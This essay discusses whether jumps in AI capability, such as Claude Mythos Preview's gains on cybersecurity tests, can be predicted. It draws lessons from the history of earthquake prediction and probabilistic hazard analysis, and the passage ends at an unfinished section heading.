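# Can sudden jumps in AI capability be predicted, or only given probabilities?

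## What counts as a jump, and two ways to anticipate one

Most measures of artificial intelligence (AI) capability rise fairly steadily as developers build larger systems and train them better. Occasionally an ability jumps, meaning it improves by clearly more than its earlier trend implied.

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a language model called Claude Mythos Preview. In one of the company's tests, a model has to turn flaws in the Firefox web browser into working attacks. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, and Anthropic had not explicitly trained it to do this (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, 2026). *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) combined about fifteen security tests into one index and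 put the model roughly seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months.

A forecaster could try to anticipate jumps in AI capability in two ways. She could look for warning signs that a particular jump is coming. Or she could estimate how often jumps of that size occur, without trying to predict the next one, so that people could prepare for them at any time. Seismologists have tried both with earthquakes. How well each approach can work for AI depends partly on the kind of jump.

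### Three meanings of "jump"

The oldest evidence concerns jumps across model sizes. Researchers give the same test to models that differ mainly in scale, then plot the scores against the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or against compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did much better. On a test of simple arithmetic, including three-digit addition, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until the version with 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion. The threshold therefore depends on the model family as well as the task, and Wei and colleagues note that better training data might lower it. They called such abilities "emergent", and researchers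 have since argued about whether the abilities themselves jump or the scoring makes gradual improvement look sudden.

A jump can also happen within a single training run. Developers save copies of a model as it trains, called checkpoints, and can test each one. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes the later one as the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated network attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI found that an early checkpoint was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in security skills, while the version that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April was much stronger. Comparing two checkpoints can show that an ability changed between them, but finding out whether it changed abruptly requires testing many checkpoints from the same run.

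Policymakers mostly worry about jumps over calendar time, meaning gains by the best available models from one month or year to the next. AISI measures the length of the security tasks that a model completes with 80% success, where length is the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether these results were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. The size of a calendar-time jump therefore depends on which earlier trend one compares it with. Measuring the jump also requires hard enough tests. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the two models solved nearly all of them, so the upper limits on their scores became very uncertain.

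Evidence about one kind of jump need not carry over to the others. Suppose an ability rises smoothly with compute, but a developer multiplies compute thirtyfold between two releases. The public sees a jump, although a researcher with models of intermediate size would see steady improvement. Now suppose a skill appears abruptly a third of the way through every training run. A chart of finished models would not show it. Some gains over calendar time involve no change in the model. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user asks a model to reason step by step. This technique made existing models much better at mathematics.

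### Training, loss and scaling laws

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose parameters start as random numbers. In pre-training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training procedure then adjusts every parameter slightly to make the actual next token more likely, and repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. As CSET points out, nobody enters facts or grammar by hand. Users give the trained model a task by writing it as text to continue. Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022) gives the example of a sentence that breaks off just before the Swahili translation of a phrase. After pre-training, developers usually train the model further to follow instructions or solve problems.

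Pre-training loss is the model's average error at predicting the next token, and lower is better. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and one tenth gives 2.30. Training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, because each token takes about two operations per parameter to predict and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 used about 2.3 × 10²² FLOPs, which implies about 300 billion training tokens.

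A scaling law is a fitted formula that links such quantities to loss or to a test score. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used form for loss. With N for parameters, D for training tokens and L for loss, it reads:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is a floor that no amount of scale removes, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the extra loss from having too few parameters and too little data. Researchers estimate A, B, α and β from trial runs. Because compute is proportional to N times D, a developer with a fixed budget can reduce one of these terms only by increasing the other. With the best split between parameters and data, the loss above the floor is proportional to compute raised to the power −αβ/(α + β). If α and β were both 0.3, that power would be −0.15, and each tenfold increase in compute would remove about 29%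 of the loss above the floor.

Curves of this kind have held over more than seven orders of magnitude, so developers rely on them for expensive decisions. Fitting them still takes care. Lourie and colleagues trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters and varied the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that developers choose before training. They could see no scaling law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations at each size, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one.

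We could forecast a model's loss perfectly and still not know what abilities it will have. Loss is an average over everything in the text, and three-digit sums make up very little of it, so a model can go from failing at them to succeeding while the average barely moves. Loss and ability are related, and Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities if their pre-training data are the same. But to predict a future model's abilities this way, we would have to know which abilities go with a loss that no model has yet reached. Developers also often change their data from one model to the next, so the same-data condition often doesn't hold.

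Scores on individual tests improve smoothly less often than loss curves might suggest. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined an earlier study of 46 downstream tasks, which test things people want a model to do. Only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, changed direction, fluctuated, showed no trend or rose suddenly. The share might differ with other models and tests. A trend in one laboratory's setup is also weak evidence about another's, since the same question-answering test, CommonsenseQA, gave a clean trend in one set of experiments and an irregular one in another, which used different models and fewer answer choices.

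### Prediction, forecast and hazard

*Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2011) distinguishes between predicting an earthquake and forecasting one. The International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting wrote the report for Italy's civil protection department after the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake killed more than 300 people. In the report, a prediction is a definite statement that an earthquake will or will not happen within a given region, period and range of magnitudes. A forecast gives a probability, above zero and below one, that it will.

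Both definitions apply to AI if the event is equally well defined. "Models will soon be good at hacking" is neither a prediction nor a forecast. A usable statement specifies the test, the score, the models that count, the deadline and the token limit. Without a token limit, two honest testers can disagree about whether the event happened. AISI allows each model 2.5 million tokens per task, and without that cap the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a task length for them.

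A precursor is an observable change that tends to come before an event. A diagnostic precursor is one reliable enough to show, with high probability, that a particular event is coming. The commission illustrates the wide gap between the two with a calculation. Long-term rates might put the chance of a large earthquake in a small area and period at 0.01%, and a cluster of small tremors might raise it to 1%. The probability gain, the ratio of the new chance to the old, is 100, so the tremors are highly informative, even though 99 times in 100 no large earthquake follows.

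The hazard approach estimates how often events of each size occur and uses those rates for planning. It needs no signal that a particular event is coming and does not predict when the next one will occur. It usually produces an exceedance probability, the chance that an event of at least a stated size happens within a stated period. Engineers use such probabilities for ground shaking when they decide how strong a building must be. An AI counterpart would be the chance that, within the next twelve months, some model scores at least six months ahead of trend on a given index of security skills.

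These approaches have to pass different tests. A warning sign for a particular jump must produce few misses and few false alarms, and avoiding false alarms is harder than it looks when jumps are rare. If a developer monitors 100 abilities while training a new model and 5 are about to jump, a signal that catches 4 of the 5 and wrongly flags one in ten of the rest will raise about 14 alarms, 10 of them false. A flagged ability is then about six times as likely to jump as one picked at random. This probability gain is useful for deciding what to test more closely, but the signal would be a poor basis for halting a training run. The alarm must also come early enough to act on, and the rule for raising it must be fixed beforehand, because someone searching afterwards can find something unusual before almost any event.

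A hazard estimate, by contrast, needs to be calibrated, meaning that events given a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten. No single outcome can show that a 10% forecast was wrong, so checking calibration takes many forecasts. If someone puts the chance of a very large jump at 5% a year, they should expect to wait about twenty years for one, on average. Calibration is not enough by itself, so the commission also asks for skill, meaning better performance than a simple reference method. It remarks that one can safely announce an earthquake above magnitude 4 somewhere in Italy next year, but that anyone with a catalogue of past earthquakes could do the same. A forecast that next year's best AI model will beat this year's also lacks skill, because anyone who knows the past trend could make it.

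Forecasters can turn a forecast into a prediction by raising an alarm whenever the probability passes some threshold. The commission explains why this seldom helps with large earthquakes. If the probability always stays low, a low threshold causes many false alarms, a high one misses most events, and no threshold avoids both problems. Whether this is also true of AI jumps is an empirical question that depends on how high the available signals can push the probability.

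### Why earthquakes

Seismology is a reasonable comparison because seismologists have publicly tried both approaches on the same events for decades. Earthquakes are sudden releases in a system that otherwise changes slowly, roughly like an abrupt gain in ability while loss falls smoothly. Seismologists also took testing seriously. An international body set up peer review for proposed precursors in the late 1980s, and researchers placed instruments on faults in Japan, California and Turkey where they expected a particular earthquake. Leila Mizrahi, in an account of forecasting practice written after the commission's report, says it is unknown whether definite prediction will ever be possible.

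AI jumps are harder to forecast than earthquakes in some ways and easier in others. Seismologists have long catalogues and a well-established rule that, in an active fault system, about 10,000 earthquakes of magnitude 2 occur for every one of magnitude 6. The record of AI jumps is short, and no equally well-established rule connects small jumps to large ones. But AI researchers can examine a model during training, or train a small one a hundred times and compare the results, while seismologists cannot rerun an earthquake. Forecasts can also affect AI development, whereas they have no effect on earthquakes. A developer who expects a jump may test harder, hold back a release or spend more to bring the jump about.

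## What decades of searching for earthquake precursors found

The largest search for earthquake precursors began in China after a series of earthquakes struck Xingtai in March 1966. Premier Zhou Enlai told the country's most senior geologist to set up a monitoring programme that could warn people before the next disaster. According to *Revisiting the predictability of the Haicheng and Tangshan earthquakes* (Sornette, Mearns and Wheatley, 2020), the programme had 35,000 amateur groups in schools, factories and public buildings at its peak. The amateurs took simple measurements, such as the electric current between two steel rods in the ground or the amount of radon, a radioactive gas, in well water. They also watched for signs from Chinese folklore, including cloudy wells and strange animal behaviour.

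### Haicheng and Tangshan

On 4 February 1975, a magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck Haicheng, in north-eastern China, shortly after officials ordered an evacuation. EARTH Magazine's *Earthquake prediction* puts the death toll at 2,041 and cites an estimate that deaths and injuries could have reached 150,000 without the evacuation. Scientific delegations came from around the world to study the success, and optimism about prediction spread to the United States.

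Later accounts gave most of the credit to foreshocks, smaller earthquakes that come shortly before a larger one nearby. In 2006 a team led by Kelin Wang of the Geological Survey of Canada examined the records and interviewed witnesses. The team found that individual scientists had made short-term predictions but the authorities had made no official one, and that only the foreshocks triggered the final decision to evacuate (That's, *This Day in History*). The team described the process as "a blend of confusion, empirical analysis, intuitive judgment, and good luck" (quoted in the geology blog Highly Allochthonous, 2006).

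Geller, Jackson and colleagues (1997) are more sceptical in *Earthquakes Cannot Be Predicted*. They point out that the foreshocks began more than 24 hours before the main shock and that many were strong enough for residents to feel, so some people may have left their homes without being told to. Belief in earthquake prediction was also a test of political loyalty in China during the Cultural Revolution, which gave officials a reason to exaggerate. People did leave their houses, and many of them probably survived because of it, but it is uncertain whether anything other than the foreshocks helped.

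The same programme gave no warning of the earthquake that struck Tangshan, about 450 km from Haicheng, on 28 July 1976 and killed at least 240,000 people. Beijing Review (2013) reports that Tangshan did not have the frequent foreshocks seen at Haicheng.

The monitoring groups had recorded many other anomalies. Sornette and colleagues use a list, published by a Chinese scientist in 1981, of 159 anomalies before the Tangshan earthquake, 102 of them in the final year. But they were scattered across a huge area. Anomalous readings of ground stress clustered more around Beijing than around Tangshan. Gravity and magnetic anomalies tended to appear farther from Tangshan as the earthquake approached, and some of the last radon anomalies were more than 400 km away. Seismologists at the time could not work out from this where or when an earthquake would occur.

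Sornette and colleagues argue that the seismologists could have done better by ignoring the details and counting anomalies of every type. The count accelerated before both earthquakes, and they believe that a curve fitted to it could have given a few days' warning of Tangshan. However, they already knew the date of the earthquake when they designed this method. The count also doesn't show where an earthquake will strike. Their list leaves out many stations that recorded nothing unusual. An official map of the stations measuring ground currents shows that 15 of 41 had no anomaly. Judging the method would require similar counts from years when no earthquake followed, because the count might often accelerate and then fall again. Sornette and colleagues say that their sample is too small to describe normal conditions.

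### Electrical signals in Greece

In 1981 the physicists Panayiotis Varotsos, K. Alexopoulos and K. Nomicos began to issue earthquake predictions for Greece based on electrical measurements in the ground. Their method is called VAN, after their initials. They reported signals weeks before earthquakes, at stations more than 100 km from the epicenters.

Seismologists argued about VAN throughout the 1990s, partly because the predictions were vague enough for the two sides to count successes differently. In *Cannot Earthquakes Be Predicted?* (*Science*, 1997), several researchers replied to Geller and colleagues. Richard Aceves and Stephen Park of the University of California, Riverside, defended VAN as a technique that scientists were still seriously evaluating. Geller and colleagues answered that some of the signals came from industrial equipment and that some of the claimed successes fell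 outside the VAN group's own stated tolerances. They added that the predictions matched earlier earthquakes much better than later ones.

Earthquakes cluster, so someone who announces one whenever the ground has recently been active will be right more often than someone who picks dates at random, even if their instruments measure nothing relevant. A fair test must therefore compare a method with a forecaster who knows about the recent activity. ICEF, the international commission on forecasting, concluded in its 2011 report that later tests had failed to confirm the abilities claimed for VAN.

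### Japan's Tokai alarm

In the mid-1970s, some researchers argued that a magnitude 8 earthquake was imminent in the Tokai region, on the Pacific coast south-west of Tokyo. The last one had happened in 1854, and historical studies put the average interval at 117 years, so the next seemed due in about 1971. In 1978, Japan passed a law that set up a system for predicting the earthquake and warning the public. According to Robert Geller, one of the system's leading critics, the Japan Meteorological Agency would monitor instruments, and if it detected a precursor, the prime minister would announce that the earthquake would hit within three days.

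No prime minister ever had to make the announcement. The Japan Times' *Earthquake advisories can save lives* (2018), which defends public warnings, acknowledges that the region had stayed quiet for the forty years since the law. Destructive earthquakes did hit Okushiri Island in 1993 and Kobe in 1995, on faults for which nobody had issued a long-term prediction. Geller and colleagues cite a government poll from September 1995, eight months after Kobe, in which 35% of the public still thought the Tokai earthquake could be predicted.

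In 2017 a panel of experts told Japan's government that highly accurate prediction of the Tokai earthquake was impossible with current knowledge, according to Portal Japan's *Info on Nankai Trough quake to be issued* (2017). The Meteorological Agency then prepared to issue a different kind of information covering the whole Nankai Trough, a much longer undersea fault zone off the Pacific coast. The government now publishes the probability of a major earthquake in that zone. In January 2025 a panel put it at 75–82% within 30 years, according to Inquirer's *Japan updates 'megaquake' preparedness plan* (2025).

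### Parkfield

Parkfield is a small settlement on the San Andreas fault in central California. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment* (Bakun and Lindh, 1985) gives an average interval of 21.9 years. The earthquakes also resembled each other. In 1934 and 1966 the main shocks began at the same place and had the same magnitude, and each came 17 minutes after a magnitude 5.1 foreshock.

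Bakun and Lindh had a physical explanation for the regularity. The movement of the Earth's plates loads this part of the fault at a steady rate, equivalent to about 2.8 cm of slip per year. Each earthquake releases about 60 cm of slip, so the fault needs about 21 years to build up the same stress again. In their model, the fault has to break once the stress reaches a fixed limit, so a nearby shock might trigger an earthquake early but nothing could delay it.

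The 1934 earthquake did not fit, since it came only 12 years after the previous one. Bakun and Lindh suggested that a magnitude 5.0 foreshock 55 hours earlier had triggered it before the stress reached the limit. The 1966 earthquake came 44 years after the one in 1922, which is twice the usual interval, so the old schedule seemed to have resumed. They therefore left out 1934 and fitted a straight line to the other five dates. If n is the earthquake's place in the series, the line is approximately:

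year = 1836.2 + 21.7n

| Earthquake (n) | Year on the fitted line | Actual year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1858 | 1857 |
| 2 | 1880 | 1881 |
| 3 | 1901 | 1901 |
| 4 | 1923 | 1922 |
| 5 (left out of the fit) | 1945 | 1934 |
| 6 | 1966 | 1966 |
| 7 | 1988 | 2004 |

The five dates lie so close to the line that the 95% interval for the seventh earthquake was only 5.2 years either side of the start of 1988. Bakun and Lindh concluded that it should happen before 1993. Most of this precision came from leaving out the 1934 earthquake. Fitting a line to all six dates in the same way gives an expected year of 1983, with a 95% interval of about 17 years either side.

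The Parkfield prediction was the first earthquake prediction that the US national evaluation council approved, according to *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment* (1993), a summary by the US Geological Survey (USGS). A 95% chance is strictly a forecast, but those involved called it a prediction.

The USGS and its partners then filled the area with instruments to observe the fault before, during and after the earthquake. They had some reason to expect a precursor, because an irrigation pipe across the fault had broken about nine hours before the 1966 earthquake, and someone had noticed fresh cracks in the ground twelve days before it. Perhaps the fault had begun to slip slowly before the earthquake. A laser system measured distances of 5 to 8 km across the fault several times a week, to within about a millimetre. Strainmeters in boreholes could detect the rock stretching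 or compressing by one part in a billion over a few hours. Wires 10 to 20 metres long, stretched across the fault, could detect a few millimetres of slip. Seismometers sent their signals to a computer that located each earthquake within minutes and alerted scientists by pager. Other instruments recorded water levels in wells and electric and magnetic fields.

In October 1992 a magnitude 4.7 earthquake met the criteria officials had agreed on in advance for a public alert. They told seven counties that there was a 37% chance of a magnitude 6 earthquake within 72 hours. The larger earthquake didn't happen, but even if such alerts were well calibrated, about 63% of them would be false alarms.

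The long-term window closed a few weeks later, after the experiment had cost about $20 million. "The assumptions that went into our hypothesis were wrong," its last chief scientist, John Langbein, told the Los Angeles Times in *Lessons of a Quake That Didn't Happen*. Steven Ward of the University of California, Santa Cruz, said that a series of fewer than about ten events tends to look more regular than it is. He thought the chance of an earthquake in the window should have been put at 32%. AI forecasters who look for regular intervals in their own short record could easily make the same mistake.

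The magnitude 6.0 earthquake came on 28 September 2004, more than eleven years late, and broke the expected section of the fault. Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, dispute that this was a partial success. They argue that a simple model with no special cycle would also have led one to expect such an earthquake, and that the original prediction was so vague in places that a chance event could well have matched it.

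The instruments were still running and recorded the earthquake in more detail than any before it. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the 2004 Parkfield Earthquake* (Harris and Arrowsmith, 2006) reports that they detected nothing statistically significant beforehand. There was no magnitude 5 foreshock either. This is the strongest single result against precursors, because researchers had chosen the place and the instruments in advance, so nobody could blame the lack of a signal on looking in the wrong place. Still, this one moderate earthquake shows only that a magnitude 6 earthquake can happen without any precursor those instruments could detect. A much larger earthquake might conceivably behave differently.

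The earthquake expected by a similar German-Turkish project on the North Anatolian fault also did not occur within the forecast period. A magnitude 7.4 earthquake struck in 1999, after that period had ended and too far west to match the forecast.

### Precursors found after the event

Researchers have reported thousands of precursors, ranging from changes in groundwater to odd behaviour in animals. Geller and colleagues object that almost all of these reports were made after the earthquake had happened. The reported signals also differ from one earthquake to the next, and often only one station recorded them.

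Chance alone can produce such a record. Suppose a region has 20 unrelated instruments, and each gives an unusual reading on 5% of days for reasons that have nothing to do with earthquakes. On any day, the probability of at least one unusual reading is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A researcher who searches the week before an earthquake is almost certain to find one, especially if she can decide afterwards what counts as unusual. She would be just as likely to find one in a week with no earthquake, but people rarely search those weeks.

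ICEF judged the most convincing electromagnetic precursors to be the magnetic disturbances recorded before the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in California and the 1993 Guam earthquake, but later studies attributed these disturbances to solar activity or faulty equipment. Only about a tenth of recorded radon anomalies came before an earthquake, so a list of just those cases makes radon look more promising than the full record does. An international panel invited researchers to nominate their best precursors. By 1994 it had rejected 31 of the 40 nominations and put only 5 on a preliminary list of significant precursors. ICEF found no precursor, on that list or elsewhere, that anyone had shown to be diagnostic.

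AI researchers face the same temptation. A training run can produce thousands of internal measurements. Researchers looking back after an ability has jumped will find some that changed shortly beforehand, whether or not they were related to the jump. A signal found this way needs testing on new runs, including runs without a jump.

### When a good signal makes a poor alarm

A genuine precursor can still be of little use for prediction. If a region has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a large earthquake on any given day, a signal might appear before 80% of these earthquakes and on only 5% of ordinary days. Even then, the chance of a large earthquake when the signal appears would be only about 1 in 630.

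Out of a million days, about 100 have an earthquake, and the signal appears before 80 of these. It also appears on 5% of the other 999,900 days, which is 49,995 false alarms. That makes 50,075 signals in all, so the chance of an earthquake after a signal is 80 ÷ 50,075, or 0.16%.

A large earthquake is about 16 times more likely than usual when the signal appears, but a city that evacuated every time would do so about 18 times a year. Large earthquakes would come about 27 years apart on average, and the signal would miss one in five of them.

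Even if the signal came before every earthquake, the chance of an earthquake after a signal would rise only to 0.2%. The chance stays low almost entirely because of false alarms on ordinary days. For an earthquake to follow the signal half the time, a signal that preceded 80% of earthquakes could appear on only about 0.008% of ordinary days, or once in 34 years. More generally, a signal present on 5% of all days can never multiply the chance of an event by more than 20, even if it precedes every event.

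If the daily chance of the event were 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 10,000, the same signal would raise it to 64%. Whether a warning sign for AI jumps would make a usable alarm therefore depends heavily on how often such jumps occur (their hazard rate).

### The argument that prediction is impossible

By the mid-1990s some seismologists thought the search had failed for a deeper reason than poor instruments. Geller and colleagues set out the argument, which rests on an idea from physics called self-organised criticality, after a meeting in London in November 1996. The standard illustration is a pile of sand to which someone adds one grain at a time. The pile steepens until it is always close to sliding. After that, the next grain may move only a few others or may start an avalanche. The outcome depends on how all the other grains are lying, so it can't be predicted from the added grain alone.

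Geller and colleagues argue that the Earth's crust is in a similar state. Any small earthquake has some chance of growing into a large one. Whether it does depends on fine details of stress and rock strength across a large volume, not just where it starts. Nobody can measure these details, and small differences in them lead to very different outcomes. So there may be no state of the ground that occurs before large earthquakes but not before small ones.

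Their main evidence is that the numbers of earthquakes of different sizes follow one smooth curve, except at the largest magnitudes. If large earthquakes had a distinct cause, one might expect a break in the curve. Kagan (1997), in *Are Earthquakes Predictable?*, adds that small earthquakes happen throughout every active region, so the conditions for starting one must exist almost everywhere. He concludes that an earthquake probably has no preparatory stage.

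Later measurements are consistent with this. Harris and Arrowsmith cite an estimate that the 2004 Parkfield earthquake began in a patch less than 30 metres across, which released less energy than a magnitude 2.2 earthquake. On the standard magnitude scale, the main shock released about 500,000 times as much energy as a magnitude 2.2 earthquake. If large and small earthquakes all begin this way, a sensor that detected the start of one would not show how big it would become. Instruments near several larger earthquakes also recorded no unusual strain beforehand, and ICEF takes this as a sign that most ruptures start in much the same way.

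Max Wyss of the University of Alaska replied to Geller and colleagues in *Cannot Earthquakes Be Predicted?* He pointed out that foreshocks precede 10–30% of large earthquakes by days or months, and he saw them as a symptom of some preparatory process. If scientists could measure that process in other ways, they might predict the main shock. In the laboratory, rocks under high stress expand and change their properties before they break, which could explain several of the reported precursors. Wyss also rejected the idea that the crust is everywhere on the verge of failure. Before a magnitude 7.2 earthquake in Hawaii in 1975, surveys had shown strain building up over decades, and the earthquake released about the same amount. He argued that a region that has just released its strain cannot immediately produce another large earthquake, however many cracks it contains.

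Aceves and Park complained about impatience in earthquake research. They argued that large earthquakes are so rare that a hypothesis about them may take many years to test, which is why most reports of precursors appear after the event. If researchers had continued earlier experiments at Hollister and Palmdale in California, they might have recorded what happened before the destructive earthquakes of 1989 and 1994. Aceves and Park also thought that public officials should decide how much uncertainty is acceptable in a warning.

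Geller and colleagues replied that people can identify a foreshock only after the larger earthquake has happened, because until then it looks like any other small earthquake. On expanding rocks, they said the ground changes that researchers reported in the 1970s had turned out to be measurement errors. They compared earthquakes to car accidents. Speeding often comes before a crash, and people can estimate how many crashes a region will have in a year, but very few cases of speeding end in a crash, and nobody can predict which ones will.

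Wyss has a good point about strain. ICEF agrees that no finite system of faults can stay permanently on the verge of a large earthquake, because the largest earthquakes lower the stress across the whole system and a quieter period follows. This gives forecasters some information about the coming decades but little about the coming week, and on that shorter timescale the evidence favours Geller and colleagues. Wyss had also cited M8, a computer program that looks for patterns in small earthquakes and issues alarms lasting months or years. Geller and colleagues dismissed its results as statistically insignificant. By 2010 M8 and related methods had a longer record, and ICEF judged that they performed better than chance, but with a probability gain of only 2 to 4.

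It is unclear whether AI abilities resemble the sandpile in this respect. If a jump depends on tiny differences between training runs, two almost identical runs should sometimes produce models with very different abilities.

### A possible signal two hours before

In 2023 the geophysicists Quentin Bletery and Jean-Mathieu Nocquet published new evidence for a precursor. They were testing an old idea, that a fault begins to slip slowly before it breaks. The movement would be far too small to see in a single GPS record, so they combined 3,026 records from stations near 90 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more (Owen 2023, *Do earthquakes produce signals before they rupture?*). Each record gave a station's position every five minutes for the 48 hours before the earthquake. When the records are added together, random errors tend to cancel, while any movement common to the earthquakes remains.

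For the first 46 hours they saw only noise. In the last two hours the combined record suggested that the faults were slipping at an accelerating rate. The researchers then examined 100,000 randomly chosen periods without a known earthquake and found a similar pattern in 0.03% of them.

Kyle Bradley and Judith Hubbard repeated the analysis using the published data and code. They suspected common-mode noise, which is error that affects most stations in a network at the same time and so does not cancel when data from neighbouring stations are added together. When they removed this noise, the two-hour signal disappeared.

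Bletery and Nocquet replied in 2025 with *Do large earthquakes start with a precursory phase of slow slip?*, which confirms that the signal vanishes after this correction. But real slip on a fault would also move many nearby stations at once, so the correction may remove a true signal along with the noise. They estimate from past records that the chance of common-mode noise producing their result is well below 1%. They also found that the signal was strongest at the locations of the coming earthquakes, and that its direction was close to the direction in which the faults later slipped. There is no obvious reason for noise to show these patterns. They do not claim to have proved that the precursor exists, and they ask others to test it further.

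If the slip is real, it would count against the view that large earthquakes have no preparatory stage, but it would not yet make prediction possible. Bletery and Nocquet already knew where and when each earthquake had happened, and they needed dozens of earthquakes to see anything. Nobody has detected the signal on a single fault as it happened. Even with much better instruments, false alarms would be a serious obstacle. Suppose a network watching one fault raised a false alarm in only 0.03% of two-hour periods. If that fault had a large earthquake every 200 years, the network would give about 260 false alarms for each earthquake, or more than one a year.

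## How earthquake hazard maps and probability forecasts work, and where they failed

Engineers must choose a building's strength decades before an earthquake hits it, so even a reliable warning a few days ahead would come too late. They need to know how hard the ground at the site is likely to shake during the building's lifetime. In the 1960s seismologists often gave a single figure, such as the "maximum credible" intensity, without defining it. Cornell (1968), in *Engineering Seismic Risk Analysis*, objected that a single figure does not show how much less likely stronger shaking is, which engineers need to know to decide whether a stronger frame is worth the money.

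Cornell's method became known as probabilistic seismic hazard analysis. It produces a curve showing how often a site should experience shaking at or above each level. Many countries, including Italy and the United States, now use such curves in their building codes.

### From faults to a rate of shaking

*Introduction to Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Baker, 2015) divides the calculation into five steps. The analyst first lists every source of damaging earthquakes near the site, most of which are faults. Where nobody has identified individual faults, as in parts of the eastern United States, the analyst outlines an area and treats an earthquake as equally likely anywhere inside it.

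Next she estimates how often each source produces earthquakes of each size. She usually relies on the Gutenberg-Richter relation:

log₁₀ N = a − bM

Here N is the number of earthquakes per year of magnitude M or greater, a reflects how active the source is, and b is usually close to 1. When b is 1, each extra unit of magnitude makes earthquakes ten times rarer. A region with two earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more should then have one of magnitude 7 or more about every 500 years, even if nobody has recorded one there. The relation must fail above some magnitude, because a fault of limited size cannot produce arbitrarily large earthquakes. The analyst therefore has to choose a maximum magnitude, often with little evidence.

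In the third step she works out how far from the site each earthquake could be. In the fourth she estimates the shaking, using a formula that other researchers fitted to thousands of recordings. Shaking varies widely even at the same distance from the same earthquake. During the 1999 Chi-Chi earthquake in Taiwan, instruments 1 to 3 km from the fault recorded shaking from 0.15 g to more than 1 g, where 1 g is the acceleration of a falling object. The formula therefore gives a probability for each level of shaking.

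Finally, she multiplies the yearly rate of each possible earthquake by the chance that it would shake the site harder than a chosen level, and adds up the results. Baker gives an example with two faults, each of which produces only one size of earthquake:

| | Fault A | Fault B |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| Distance from the site | 10 km | 20 km |
| Earthquakes per year | 0.01 | 0.002 |
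| Median peak shaking | 0.38 g | 0.56 g |
| Chance that an earthquake exceeds 1 g | 4.3% | 15.8% |
| Times per year that shaking exceeds 1 g | 0.00043 | 0.00032 |

The total rate is 0.00075 per year, or about once in 1,340 years. Fault B breaks a fifth as often as Fault A, but it causes 42% of the shaking above 1 g, compared with 23% of the shaking above 0.38 g. Estimates of the strongest shaking therefore depend heavily on the rarest earthquakes, for which analysts have the least data.

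Cornell's example was a site in Turkey, 40 km from a major fault system with a record covering 1,953 years. He found that the shaking expected there once every T years, on average, was about 0.98 × ln(6.9T) on the Mercalli scale, which runs from 1 to 12. That gives 6.4 for a 100-year period and 8.7 for 1,000 years. The formula also implies that designing for about 0.7 more on the scale would halve the yearly risk.

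### Ten per cent in fifty years

To turn a rate into a probability, analysts usually assume that earthquakes follow a Poisson process, in which events occur independently at a constant average rate. If λ is the rate per year, the chance of at least one event in t years is:

P = 1 − e^(−λt)

Many hazard maps show the level of shaking that has a 10% chance of being exceeded in 50 years. Setting P to 0.10 and t to 50 gives e^(−50λ) = 0.90, so the yearly rate λ is −ln(0.90) ÷ 50, or about 0.0021. The average time between such events, called the return period, is 1 ÷ λ, or about 475 years. In Baker's two-fault example, the level of shaking exceeded at this rate is about 0.7 g.

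The California Department of Conservation's *Probabilistic Seismic Hazards Assessment* uses the same convention, describing a 10% chance in 50 years as a 1 in 475 chance each year. Dividing 10% by 50 would give 1 in 500, which is slightly too low because it ignores the possibility of two or more events in the same 50 years.

A return period of 475 years is an average, and the actual intervals between events vary. The chance of at least one such event in any 475 years is only 63%. Under the Poisson assumption, an earthquake is never overdue, and a site that shook violently last year has the same 0.21% chance this year. Baker defends the assumption because it is simple, seems to fit most observations and rarely changes the final result much. It works less well when one fault dominates the hazard, breaks at fairly regular intervals and has been quiet for longer than average.

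The probability also depends on assumptions that experts disagree about, such as the maximum magnitude. Analysts repeat the calculation under different assumptions and average the results, giving more weight to the assumptions they find more plausible. The published curve is therefore partly a summary of expert opinion.

Forecasters could use the Poisson formula for jumps in AI capability, but they would have very little data to estimate the rate from. Suppose someone finds two jumps of a given size in eight years of records. The best estimate is one every four years, which implies a 22% chance of at least one in the next year. But the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about one every 33 years to almost one a year, so the chance for next year could be from 3% to 59%. Even this range assumes the rate stays constant, which is doubtful when developers keep changing their methods and spending.

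### Short-term forecasts from clusters

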